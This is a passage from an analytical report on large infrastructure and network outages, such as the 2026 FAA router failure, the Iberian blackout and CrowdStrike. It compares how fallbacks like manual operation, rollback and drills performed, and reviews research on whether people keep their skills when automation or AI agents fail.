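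Unlike Rogers' staff, L3Harris could still control the network, so the delay came mainly from finding where to act. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the stop would have been shorter if the company had found and isolated the router sooner (Funk, 2026, *DOT's Duffy said ground stop might have been shorter*). The case gives some support to automatic diagnosis, because software could probably trace a large number of connection attempts to two sites within minutes, as long as its monitoring data did not travel over the flooded lines.

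The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights that day but cautioned that some had other causes. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports more than 18,000 disrupted flights and 1.5 million affected passengers over three days.

### What investigators have and have not established

The main sequence of events is fairly well established. Excess connection attempts destabilised the network, the new equipment at El Dorado was involved, and blocking the two sites ended the trouble. Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop* reports that investigators had recreated what happened at El Dorado by November 17. The FAA found no indication of a cyberattack. In early December, the organisations still disagreed about why the equipment behaved as it did, and each tended to place the fault elsewhere.

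Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told Congress on December 1 that the primary fibre line at El Dorado was faulty. Technicians had tried and failed to install the router on October 21. On November 13 a technician who did not know about the fault could not configure the router properly, but eventually forced the installation through. The installation set off a flood of messages over a backup copper line. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) reports that Bedford called the bad installation the preliminary root cause. He also described a design flaw that nobody had noticed until three elements combined at the same moment.

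L3Harris (2026) instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which it said the change from copper to fibre had made worse. It had asked the manufacturer of one of them to change its software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the maker of the new equipment, replied that its device had worked exactly as the installer configured it, and that it was not the manufacturer L3Harris had asked. The FAA had said it was replacing routers made by Cisco, which declined to comment. The software that needs changing may therefore be in the older equipment, but neither L3Harris nor Cisco has confirmed this.

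Duffy told the Senate on December 2 that L3Harris had misconfigured the router, creating a loop of data. ABC News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026) contrasts this account with Bedford's emphasis on the fibre. Duffy also blamed inadequate monitoring and admitted that the FAA had not supervised its contractor closely enough. His department then asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris's testing, installation and monitoring, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). L3Harris welcomed the investigation but disputed Duffy's claim that it had not provided its test logs.

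These explanations could all be partly right. The three elements Bedford had in mind might be a faulty line, a forced configuration and an old router that reacted badly to the result. One technician's mistake is less convincing as the whole explanation because of the trouble at Amarillo, which means that two sites with new routers seem to have malfunctioned.

The FAA treated the problem as a possible common cause before it had an answer. Technicians switched off the suspect function on the two routers and on more than 60 others of the same make, and the agency paused further installations. With one organisation now able to change all the equipment, this response was much quicker than the one in 1991, when telephone companies with the same faulty software did not warn each other.

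L3Harris had earlier installed 68 similar devices without trouble, but that record is limited evidence of safety. Even if one installation in 100 caused a flood, 68 in a row would go well about half the time (0.99 to the power of 68 is 0.505). A fault that requires three conditions at once could easily be rarer than one in 100, and a staged rollout might not reveal it unless engineers deliberately tested failed lines and mismatched equipment.

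### The six outages compared

| Outage | Trigger | How it spread | What controllers could not see or reach | What ended it | Duration | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US emergency calls, April 2014 | Counter reached its limit | One centre served call centres in seven states | Severity of the failure | Manual transfer to Miami | About 6 hours | 6,600 failed emergency calls |
| CenturyLink, December 2018 | Four malformed packets | Each machine copied them to its neighbours | Much of the equipment | Removal of the module and channels, and a filter | Almost 37 hours | Up to 22 million customers |
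| Rogers, July 2022 | Staff removed a filter | Routing information overloaded the shared core | Management network, error logs and colleagues | Staff isolated the cause and restored the core | About 26 hours | More than 12 million customers |
| Optus, November 2023 | Surge of routing information | About 90 routers disconnected themselves | Some of the disconnected routers | Remote resets and site visits | Up to 14 hours | About 10 million customers |
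| AWS, October 2025 | Conflict between two automatic processes | Other services depended on the database | Some internal tools | Manual correction, then limits on automation | About 15 hours | No published customer count |
| US air traffic, November 2026 | New router; exact cause in dispute | Connection attempts flooded older equipment | Source of the flood | Contractor blocked two sites | Under 5 hours | 12,462 cancelled flights, not all due to the failure |

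The 1990 pattern broadly recurred in later outages. One fault or change affected many sites because they shared software, settings or a central service, and automatic responses often made the failure larger or longer. In 1990, switches that recovered from a fault disabled their neighbours. In 2018 the machines forwarded the harmful packets, in 2023 the routers cut themselves off, and in 2025 the health checks removed working equipment.

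The outages differed in what slowed the repair. Intrado and L3Harris had the means to act but didn't know what was wrong or where. Rogers quickly knew that its network was down but couldn't access it to find the cause. Out-of-band access would have helped greatly at Rogers, probably at CenturyLink and Optus, and very little at Intrado, which needed a better alarm.

People ended each outage, but they also helped start several. Staff at Rogers removed the filter, a routine upgrade preceded the Optus failure, and a technician in Arkansas continued an installation that was going badly. This agrees with the outage statistics, in which company staff caused many failures and repaired many others.

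None of the inquiries shows that a larger staff would have shortened the outages, because none compared similar networks with different numbers of controllers. Duffy told senators that people with the skills to supervise such work were hard to find, which suggests that a shortage of expertise mattered in 2026. The economist Paul Krugman argued that government staff cuts had contributed to the failure, but EconoTimes found nothing in the official material to establish this.

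### Which failures receive an inquiry

Regulators usually investigate an outage because it was very large or because people could not reach the emergency services. If Intrado's calls had moved to Miami automatically within a minute, there would have been no FCC report and no fine. The outages that lead to inquiries are therefore those in which the automatic fallback failed, so the fact that people ended all six is weak evidence of how often people are needed. Several other large outages occurred within a few days in November 2026. Hochstein (2026) lists them in *Incidents in the news*, but he could find no public explanation for some of them.

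Successful work is missing as well, such as the thousands of sites that L3Harris says it has moved to fibre largely without interrupting service.

Inquiries also favour specific causes that a company can correct, such as a counter limit, a missing filter or a misconfigured router. Thin staffing, lost expertise and weak supervision are harder to link to a particular moment, so reports tend to treat them as background. In 2009 a similar failure of the FAA's network delayed 820 flights, and the inspector general attributed it to a technician who had set up a router incorrectly. The technician worked for Harris, which later merged into L3Harris. Correcting the router evidently did not solve the wider problem of contractor oversight. Matthew Hampton, a former assistant inspector general for aviation, told Funk that the FAA had a long history of overseeing contractors poorly.

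Companies have reasons to prefer some explanations of an outage over others, since fines and contracts may depend on the cause. After the Optus outage, Optus's parent company, Singtel, denied that the upgrade at its international network was the root cause and pointed to the safety limits on Optus's routers. The outage would not have happened without both, so calling only one the root cause was largely a decision about who should have prevented it. The dispute among the FAA, L3Harris and HPE may turn out to be similar.

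## Recoveries and drills: which fallbacks worked

Fallbacks that work seldom lead to an inquiry, so they leave little record. NSTAC, a committee of company executives who advised the US president, described one in a footnote to its *Report on the Likelihood of a Widespread Telecommunications Outage* (1997). When a blackout spread across the western United States on July 2, 1996, 87 of one telephone company's 1,475 switches, serving about 70,000 customers, had to run on generators or batteries. Technicians travelled to the switches running on batteries, and the company sent extra generators to offices where heat was exhausting the generators there. The company reported that its network stayed fully operational.

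AT&T's New York office also had working batteries in September 1991, but nobody acted on its alarms. A blackout across several states is much harder to overlook than a faulty rectifier in one building, so the technicians in 1996 knew they had a few hours and what to do in that time.

### Working by hand after a cyberattack

On the afternoon of December 23, 2015, attackers took over the control-room computers of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies. They used the controllers' own software to open circuit breakers at dozens of substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's security centre, and SANS, a security training organisation, describes how the attackers then tried to prevent a recovery. They erased workstations and servers, and loaded malicious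 software into the devices that passed commands to the substations, so that even a repaired control room could not close the breakers remotely. Thousands of calls flooded at least one company's customer line, and the attackers had reprogrammed a backup power supply so that the company's own buildings would lose electricity.

The companies recovered by switching to manual operation. They disconnected infected computers from the grid, as Insurance Journal (2016) reported, and sent crews to close the breakers by hand. Kyivoblenergo, which supplied the region around Kyiv, lost 30 substations for three hours. E-ISAC and SANS do not say how many people the recovery took. If each substation took a crew one hour, including travel (an invented figure), Kyivoblenergo would have needed at least ten crews to restore all 30 in three hours.

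The total number of substations is uncertain. E-ISAC and SANS give at least 27 for all three companies, fewer than Kyivoblenergo reported for itself, and thought the true number was probably higher. CyOTE, a US programme on the security of industrial equipment, puts it at more than 50 in its *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025).

Manual operation restored the supply within hours, but it did not restore the control system. Two months later, the US Department of Homeland Security found that the companies were still running their networks under constraints. At substations where the attackers had destroyed the communication devices, a person had to visit for each switching operation until the company replaced the devices.

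This fallback worked under favourable conditions. The breakers still had hand controls that the attackers could not reach, and the companies had crews who knew how to use them. The outage was also small compared with Ukraine's whole grid. If the attack had hit ten times as many substations, the number of crews would probably have limited the recovery, as it limited repairs in the earlier example.

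The companies used three different control systems, but this gave them little protection because the attackers had been inside their networks for more than six months and had learned to operate all three. The variety would have helped against an accidental programming error. E-ISAC and SANS think automation had made the companies attractive targets because it let someone open many breakers remotely.

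Manual operation is harder when workers need information as well as physical controls. On March 19, 2019, ransomware encrypted files across Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium and energy company with about 35,000 employees in 40 countries. Hydro refused to pay the ransom, disconnected its plants from the company network, and told them to work by hand where they could.

The results varied greatly within the company, according to Hydro's own bulletins:

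| Part of Hydro | Output after the attack |
|---|---|
| Power stations, bauxite and alumina | Normal |
| Aluminium smelters | Normal, with more manual work |
| Extruded products | About 50% in the first days, then 70–80% after a week |
| Building systems (part of the extrusion business) | Almost at a standstill after a week |

A smelter makes much the same metal every day, so experienced staff can keep it running from instruments in the plant. Extrusion plants shape aluminium to each customer's order, but they had lost access to many of those orders. Plants with printed orders and procedures could keep some lines going, and retired employees returned to help at some sites. Hydro estimated that the first week cost 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner, or about $40 million, most of it in the extrusion business.

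Hydro's bulletins do not compare plants that had paper records with similar plants that did not, so the difference in output probably reflects the type of product as well as the quality of preparation. Relying on returning retirees is also a temporary fallback, because Hydro will not always have former staff who learned the work before automation.

### Why a quick rollback left millions of repairs

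A rollback, which returns machines to the previous version of their software, is much faster than repairing them by hand, but it only works on machines that can still receive it. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to Windows computers running its software. The software expected 21 inputs where only 20 existed, and trying to read the missing one crashed the computer. Microsoft estimated that this affected 8.5 million machines, fewer than 1% of those running Windows. The affected machines included computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres.

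CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but most of the others could not recover on their own. Each time one restarted, it loaded the same file and usually crashed before it could download the correction. Somebody generally had to start the machine in a restricted mode, delete the file and restart. If the disk was encrypted, they first had to find its recovery key, and some companies kept those keys on servers that had crashed too.

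If each repair took 15 minutes (an invented figure), 8.5 million repairs would take about 2.1 million hours. But CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of its Windows installations were online again by July 25, six days after the failure. Repairs went this quickly because thousands of organisations each fixed their own machines. A single company with as many computers and a small technical staff would have taken much longer.

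Within 78 minutes CrowdStrike had a diagnosis that applied to every site, but the correction still had to be applied machine by machine. Recovery also took longer where other work had piled up. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-assignment system could not catch up with the disruption after the computers were running again. Other large American airlines recovered sooner.

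A staged rollout would almost certainly have limited the damage from CrowdStrike's faulty file, because the file crashed computers as soon as they used it. CrowdStrike already tested new versions of its main program in stages but sent data files of this kind to all customers at once. It has since started releasing these files in stages too. The fault in AT&T's December 1989 update would have been much harder to catch this way.

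### Restarting the Iberian grid

On April 28, 2025, the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal shut down completely at 12:33 p.m. Most power stations cannot restart by themselves because they need electricity from the grid to run their pumps, fans and controls. To begin restoring power, engineers can bring in electricity from a neighbouring country or use a black-start plant, which can start from its own batteries or generators. A black-start plant first supplies a small separate area, called an island. Engineers then add customers gradually, to keep generation and demand in balance, and join the islands together when each is stable.

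They used both methods that day. The following times come mainly from ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European transmission operators.

| Source of power | Result | Time after the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| First line from France | Worked | 11 minutes |
| Line from Morocco | Worked | 31 minutes |
| Second connection from France | Worked | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| Black-start hydroelectric plants in Spain | Eight islands running, but attempts in several regions failed | About 3 hours |
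| Portugal's two black-start plants | Worked after failed attempts | 3 hours 38 minutes and 4 hours 53 minutes |
| First line from Spain to Portugal | Worked | 6 hours 3 minutes |

The count of eight islands comes from Power Peak Digest. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the final report by ENTSO-E's expert panel, attempts to restart from local plants failed in Galicia, East Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia. Engineers had to restore power to these regions from neighbouring ones.

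Portugal had contracts with only two black-start plants, the Castelo de Bode hydroelectric station and the Tapada do Outeiro gas plant. At first, engineers reconnected customers in steps of about five megawatts, according to *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout* by the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC. The grid operator REN (2025) reported that day that Tapada do Outeiro supplied parts of Greater Porto. The connection to Spain then made the recovery much faster, because a large grid absorbs each new load more easily than a single plant can.

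Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored after almost 12 hours, and Spain's after about 15 and a half. Restoring power to customers took longer, because a substation can have power before the local lines beyond it do. At 10 p.m., REN had restored 85 of its 89 substations and switching stations, but only about 2.5 million of Portugal's more than six million consumers had power (REN, *Only 4 substations to be connected at 10:00 p.m*, 2025). In Spain, 99.95% of demand was back by 7 a.m., about 18 and a half hours after the blackout, according to the grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025).

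The expert panel found several reasons for the delays besides the plants that failed to start. Rooftop solar panels came back on with nobody controlling them and upset the balance in some islands, and controllers could not see how much the panels were producing. Voice communications failed at local distribution companies and power stations, although the transmission operators' own systems kept working. A black start depends on staff at many companies being able to talk to each other, and the public telephone network is a poor choice for this because it also needs electricity.

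The case is good evidence for keeping several sources of restart power. A plan that relied only on the black-start plants in Galicia or Andalusia would have failed there, and a plan that relied only on France would have started more slowly in Portugal. It is weaker evidence of how many people are needed, because the published accounts give times and megawatts but not staffing levels.

### Isolation at the border but not within Spain

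France and Morocco could help because their own grids stayed live. Within seconds of the first large losses, automatic equipment disconnected the alternating-current lines to both countries. According to Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), these disconnections kept the French grid out of the collapse and sped up the recovery.

Nothing similar could have kept the power on in part of Spain. The lines within the peninsula form a dense mesh, which normally makes the supply more reliable because power can flow around a broken line. Red Eléctrica explains that the protection equipment could not have isolated the troubled area, since nobody could know in advance how much generation and demand would be on each side. A region that separated with too little generation would have collapsed a little later.

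The automatic defences within Spain and Portugal worked as designed but did not stop the collapse. They disconnected customers when the grid's frequency fell, which is the right response to a shortage of generation, but the underlying problem was high voltage. Each power station that disconnected had been helping to hold the voltage down, so its loss pushed the voltage up and caused others to disconnect. Disconnecting customers also raises the voltage, and Red Eléctrica thinks this spread the problem to northern Spain. Red Eléctrica ran the grid, so it has an interest in how people explain the blackout, but the expert panel agreed that the defences were unsuited to this kind of collapse.

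People were too slow to prevent the collapse. Red Eléctrica's controllers could lower the voltage by manually connecting devices called shunt reactors. They had disconnected some a few minutes earlier, when the voltage was low. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides for journalists, shows that about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32 and the controllers did not have time to connect the rest. The panel recommended automatic switching.

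Automation and human controllers were therefore useful on different timescales. The main losses of generation took less than 30 seconds, which left no time for a person to diagnose them. The restart took many hours and involved failed attempts, changes of plan and negotiations between companies. An AI agent might help with both tasks, but it would need power, a connection to the equipment and reliable information about rooftop solar panels, all of which were scarce that afternoon.

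### When the fallback is part of the problem

Two failures in the United States began with work on the backup. Pilots must check FAA notices about closed runways, broken equipment and other hazards before a flight. The system that distributes these notices failed on the evening of January 10, 2023. The FAA later found that contractors had accidentally deleted files while correcting the synchronisation between the live database and its backup.

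The FAA used a telephone hotline to keep aircraft departing overnight. According to the Associated Press, the hotline could not cope when traffic increased in the morning, and the FAA stopped all domestic departures. It lifted the stop at about 8:55 a.m. Taylor (2023) reports in *What is the FAA's Notice to Air Missions (NOTAM)?* that airlines had delayed 1,974 flights and cancelled 288 by 10:30 a.m. Many more delays followed because crews and aircraft missed later flights.

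A telephone fallback that passes its test at night may fail in the morning, because its capacity is fixed while demand changes with the time of day. In a hypothetical service, 20 people who spend five minutes on each call can answer 240 calls an hour. That might be enough at 3 a.m., but it would leave most callers waiting if 2,000 flights needed information every hour.

People once regularly got the notices by telephone. *Flights Slowly Begin Resuming Across United States As Ground Stop Lifts*, a short item from the local radio station ESPN Quad Cities, reports that the internet eventually replaced an earlier hotline. If the FAA had less telephone capacity in 2023 than it once did, the telephone service is an example of a fallback that shrank because nobody needed it. However, the item is weak evidence and does not give the capacity of either hotline.

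In the other case, Workday was apparently testing its backup. The company provides payroll and personnel software to large organisations and keeps a second site that can take over if the main one fails. On November 13, 2026, services at that site unexpectedly wrote to the live databases, which left some data inconsistent. Hochstein could find no public report from Workday, so he pieced this together from news coverage and a notice by Florida Atlantic University, a customer. According to one of the articles he lists, a backup test took payroll and timekeeping offline.

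If that account is right, the failure came from a difficulty that all such sites have. A backup site needs permission to change live data in order to take over, so something has to prevent it from using that permission during a test. A mistaken write can also be harder to recover from than an ordinary outage, after which a service can resume where it left off. Somebody has to work out which records are wrong, and some of the errors may already have spread to the backup copies.

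### What planned tests find

Tests are still worthwhile despite these accidents, because without them operators would discover the faults during an emergency. American reliability rules require grid operators to have each designated black-start unit tested at least once every three years. The unit has to start without help from the grid and then energise a dead section of it. ENTSO-E's expert panel recommended a similar interval for Europe, with tests that check whether a plant can keep an island stable as well as start. Digital Substation, a trade publication, adds that plants should repeat the test after any significant change to their voltage controls or protective equipment. This is sensible, because a successful test is weak evidence of how equipment will perform after engineers have altered it.

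A test every three years provides evidence very slowly. A plant with a 26% chance of failing to start would still have about a 5% chance (0.74¹⁰) of passing ten tests in a row. Ten consecutive passes, which would take about 30 years, therefore don't rule out a plant that fails one time in four. An operator can learn faster by combining results from many similar plants, but only about causes that affect them one at a time. If 20 plants pass on 20 different days, the operator still doesn't know whether they would all start on the same day, with the telephones out of order and the same few specialists needed at every plant.

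In a 2017 joint review, American regulators asked utilities how they would restore their grids without the computer systems that normally monitor and control them. The utilities expected to manage, but more slowly and with many more people in the field. Their answers, based on plans and experience of smaller outages, are consistent with what happened in Ukraine, but no American utility has had to restore power across a large region without those systems.

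Industry-wide exercises can test coordination between organisations. The largest in North America is GridEx, which E-ISAC has run every two years since 2011. Participants spend two days responding to simulated cyber and physical attacks on the grid, and in November 2023 more than 15,000 people from about 250 organisations took part. After several of these exercises, the organisers recommended better backup communications between utilities, telephone companies and government, and the Iberian blackout suggests that their concern was justified.

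GridEx does not switch off any real equipment, so it can show that two companies have different ideas about who should call whom, but not whether a breaker will move or a generator will start. The participants also know the date and have their experienced staff ready. The joint restoration training that ENTSO-E's panel proposed, to be held at least every three years, would have the same limits unless it included real equipment.

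Cloud companies can test their fallbacks by disabling parts of their own systems on purpose, a method known as fault injection. Since about 2010, the video company Netflix has used a program called Chaos Monkey to shut down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are present to deal with the results. In September 2014, AWS had to restart many of its machines to fix a security flaw, which put Netflix's preparation to the test. AWS restarted 218 of Netflix's more than 2,700 database servers, and 22 of those did not come back. Netflix's automatic systems replaced them, and the company reported no downtime.

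Netflix also practised moving all its traffic out of one AWS region. When the DynamoDB database failed in northern Virginia in September 2015, Netflix moved its users to other regions and had only a brief disruption. Netflix reported these successes itself, but they are among the best evidence that automatic recovery can work well with little human help, provided engineers have rehearsed the failure and kept enough spare capacity elsewhere.

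Facebook ran a similar programme of "storm" drills, which took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. On October 4, 2021, engineers doing routine maintenance issued a command that disconnected all of the company's data centres from each other. A tool should have blocked the command, but it had an error. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unavailable for about six hours. The company's out-of-band network also failed, so engineers had to travel to the data centres and get past their physical security.

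Facebook's engineers said the drills had taught them how to bring services back gradually, without a surge that would have caused new crashes. But they had never simulated the loss of the entire network between data centres, so the first part of the recovery, getting access to their own equipment, was unfamiliar.

Drills can only test scenarios that somebody has thought of and is willing to carry out. A company can shut down one server at almost no risk, but few would deliberately disconnect every data centre, and no grid operator would black out a country to time the restart. Companies therefore mostly rehearse small failures that they already handle well. If AI agents take over repairs, a company could also switch the agents off for a shift and let people run the network, which would be fairly inexpensive and safe. This drill would test the staff's knowledge of the network, though perhaps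 not their ability to handle a fault that had also confused the agents.

### How the fallbacks compare

The table combines these cases with those from earlier sections. The entries on cost and decay are partly inferred from how each fallback works, because few companies publish what they spend on fallbacks or how often they test them.

| Fallback | When it held | Capacity | Main cost | How it decays without use |
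|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older parallel system | The fault could not affect it, as with AT&T's older signalling system in 1990 | Most of AT&T's calls that day, but less as customers move to the new system | Two sets of equipment, spare parts and skills | It disappears when the company finishes the replacement |
| Manual operation | Hand controls worked and trained people could reach them, as in Ukraine | Full supply in Ukraine; from almost nothing to normal output at Hydro | Wages, travel and practice | Skilled people leave, and paper procedures go out of date |
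| Rollback | The old version still worked and machines could receive it, as at AT&T in 1990 | Every machine that is still reachable | Storage and testing of old versions | New data and connected systems stop working with the old version |
| Isolation of regions | A boundary already existed and the healthy side could support itself, as in France | Protects the healthy side, and can carry the other side's users if there is room | Spare capacity on each side | Growth uses up the spare capacity, and new shared services cross the boundary |
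| Out-of-band access | It had its own cables, power and logins | One engineer can reach many sites but cannot replace broken hardware | A second network | Passwords expire, and changes to the main network create hidden links |
| Service from a competitor | The competitor did not share the fault and customers knew how to switch, as with MCI and Sprint in 1990 | The competitor's unused capacity | A second contract, or agreements between companies | Customers forget how to switch, and competitors come to share suppliers |

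Most of the evidence for out-of-band access comes from outages where it was missing or failed. Rogers, Optus and Facebook had long outages partly for this reason.

Falling back on a competitor's network takes preparation. Callers could switch by themselves in 1990, but a company that has lost its own network cannot easily hand over millions of customers in an afternoon. NSTAC found in 1997 that telephone companies planned their recoveries separately and that coordination between them was weak. It was also unclear who in government had the authority to remove legal obstacles during a widespread outage. The committee thought such an outage was unlikely, but recommended that the president have the industry and government work out a joint plan.

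Several of these fallbacks depend on each other. A rollback needs access to the machines, which requires out-of-band access or a person on site if the main network is down. Crews need telephones to coordinate manual operation. Isolating a region helps most if a neighbour then supplies power for the restart. A company therefore has to check which dependencies its fallbacks share before counting them as independent.

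Fallbacks also decay at different rates. A rollback may stop being possible after a few weeks of further changes, whereas an operator's skills may last for years. An older parallel system can work perfectly until the company removes it. The loss of crews is probably the least visible, because ordinary outages do not reveal it. Kyivoblenergo's three-hour recovery depended on having enough people within driving distance of 30 substations on the same afternoon.

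## Experiments: can people take over when automation fails

The crews who restored the substations around Kyiv still had jobs, knew how to work the breakers and soon found out which ones were open. Automation can take away each of these advantages. A company may dismiss its network controllers or not replace those who retire. Controllers who stay may lose skills they no longer use. Even a skilled controller may not know what the network is doing when the automation fails.

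These problems differ in how long they take to fix and how much downtime they cause. A controller may need only minutes or hours to learn the current state of a network, but recovering a faded skill takes practice, and rebuilding a team could take years. In the earlier example of 100 simultaneous faults, slow repairs by unpractised crews added 1,100 site-hours of downtime, and dismissing eight of the ten crews added 4,000. If all ten crews were in practice but spent the first half-hour finding out what had happened, the delay would add only 50. Experiments can measure faded skill and poor awareness but not the loss of staff, because researchers always have somebody to test.

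### Awareness of what the system is doing

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people make navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. They varied how much control each person kept. When the expert system failed, people who understood the situation poorly took longer to decide what to do. Those who had kept more control lost less awareness of the situation. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they had stopped working on the problem and were passively processing the program's answers.

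*Humanwashing* (2026), a paper about the phrase "human in the loop", points out that Endsley and Kiris were mainly concerned with the flow of information. A controller who approves every repair by an AI agent has formal control of the network, but may still be out of the loop if the agent reads the alarms and the controller reads only the agent's summary.

Automation can improve awareness as well as reduce it. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had 30 people perform a simulated control task at several levels of automation, with occasional failures. When the computer chose between options, people had less work and better awareness, but performance improved only slightly. When the computer carried out the actions, performance improved more in normal conditions, but people recovered less well from failures. By contrast,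 Tao (2021) found that highly automated emergency procedures for nuclear plants let operators perform well with less mental effort but reduced their awareness.

More automation improves performance while it works but makes failures harder to handle. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. A pooled analysis of 18 studies from aviation, process control and similar work supports it. However, Jamieson and Skraaning did not find the trade-off when expert operators performed realistic tasks in a simulator of a complete nuclear control room, and they consider the evidence for it weak in complex work (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020).

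Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that this experiment did not properly test the prediction. If extra automation does not help people in normal conditions, an experiment provides little evidence about whether such help leads to worse performance when the automation fails. Because of this dispute, the size of the effect is uncertain for experienced staff, who may know their plant well enough to catch up quickly.

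### Pilots without their usual automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours. Each pilot flew with different combinations of automation switched off, in a full flight simulator session of about five hours. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but offered no advice.

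The pilots had mostly kept their ability to fly by hand. With the autopilot and the display that recommends control movements off, they left the assigned course in only one of 48 tests during arrival. Only two of the 16 had said they at least sometimes practised flying this way. They made some speed and altitude errors, and the worst result came from partial automation. During a missed approach, when a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away, pilots who followed the recommended movements by hand missed the assigned speed in 12 of 32 tests, compared with two of 32 without the recommendations.

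Navigation without the flight management computer went much worse. All the pilots had learned to navigate by radio beacons, and 15 of the 16 could still tune one and fly to it. But four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart, three went below the minimum altitude, and six did not fly the correct heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a serious error. The pilots generally remembered how to use the equipment but did not keep track of where they were and what came next.

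Casner and colleagues then disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults.

| Fault | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Consequence | Found the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter showed the wrong height | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 left the assigned altitude | 13 |
| Heading indicator showed the wrong direction | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 left the assigned heading | 9 |
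| All airspeed indicators were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall | 15 |

Noticing a fault was much easier than dealing with it. In the airspeed test, half the pilots triggered the stall warning at least four times, and one triggered it 13 times.

The experiment did not compare these pilots with others who flew without automation, or with their own earlier performance, so it does not show how much skill they had lost. An older study that Casner and colleagues describe gives better evidence of decline. Pilots in that study trained to a good standard, had to stop flying for four months and were then tested again. Their hand control held up well, but their memory for procedures and ability to visualise their position had deteriorated significantly.

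### Endoscopists with and without AI

Medical studies come closer to measuring how routine use of AI affects skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres then turned the AI on or off depending on the date of the examination.

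The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The share in which the endoscopist found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using AI, while using it, and after its removal. The Norwegian team counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the table compares changes within each study rather than levels across studies.

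| Endoscopists | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, after its introduction or removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced Norwegians did no better or worse without AI at the end than at the start. The experienced ones' performance hardly changed in any phase. But the study could have missed a moderate decline, because the confidence interval for the experienced group includes both a fall from 28.3% to about 23% and a small improvement.

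Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the contrast. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish result might therefore reflect a temporary habit of looking less carefully, which disappears once people know they will no longer have AI. If so, the result is still a concern for manual fallback, because controllers taking over from failed AI agents would have been relying on those agents the day before.

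Other changes may also have affected the Polish result. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The fall was larger at the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it was introduced, although this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Since AI normally raises detection, the patients or the workload may have changed.

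*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss after exposure to AI only in the Polish study. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, found that unassisted detection did not decline. But endoscopists may improve with experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

### Engineers and controllers who work with AI agents

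Research on on-call engineers has so far focused on how well they work with an AI agent, and much less on what they can do when it stops working. In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, D'Antonio and Xie (2025) followed eight engineers at Amazon Web Services through 232 incident tickets over 17 weeks. For each ticket, an AI agent searched the team's runbook (its written repair procedures), examined logs, and posted a first assessment, usually within about 36 seconds. The engineers made the decisions. In the second phase, the agent also compared its assessment with the actual repair and suggested changes to the runbook.

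The engineers said the agent helped them resolve problems faster, and D'Antonio and Xie saw repair times fall after the third week. But in the complete figures, the average time a ticket stayed open rose between the first and second phases, from 4.2 to 4.7 days for tickets from automatic alarms and from 7.8 to 9.6 days for those from customers. A few slow weeks dominate these averages, so they do not show whether the agent made people faster or slower. The agent used Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, and later models might give better assessments.

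Because the agent worked on every incident, the study could not measure how well the engineers would have managed without it. The runbook may help guard against lost knowledge, since people can read it when the agent is unavailable. It grew from about 61,000 words to 76,000 in the first eight weeks, but D'Antonio and Xie found no clear evidence that it became better organised or more specific.

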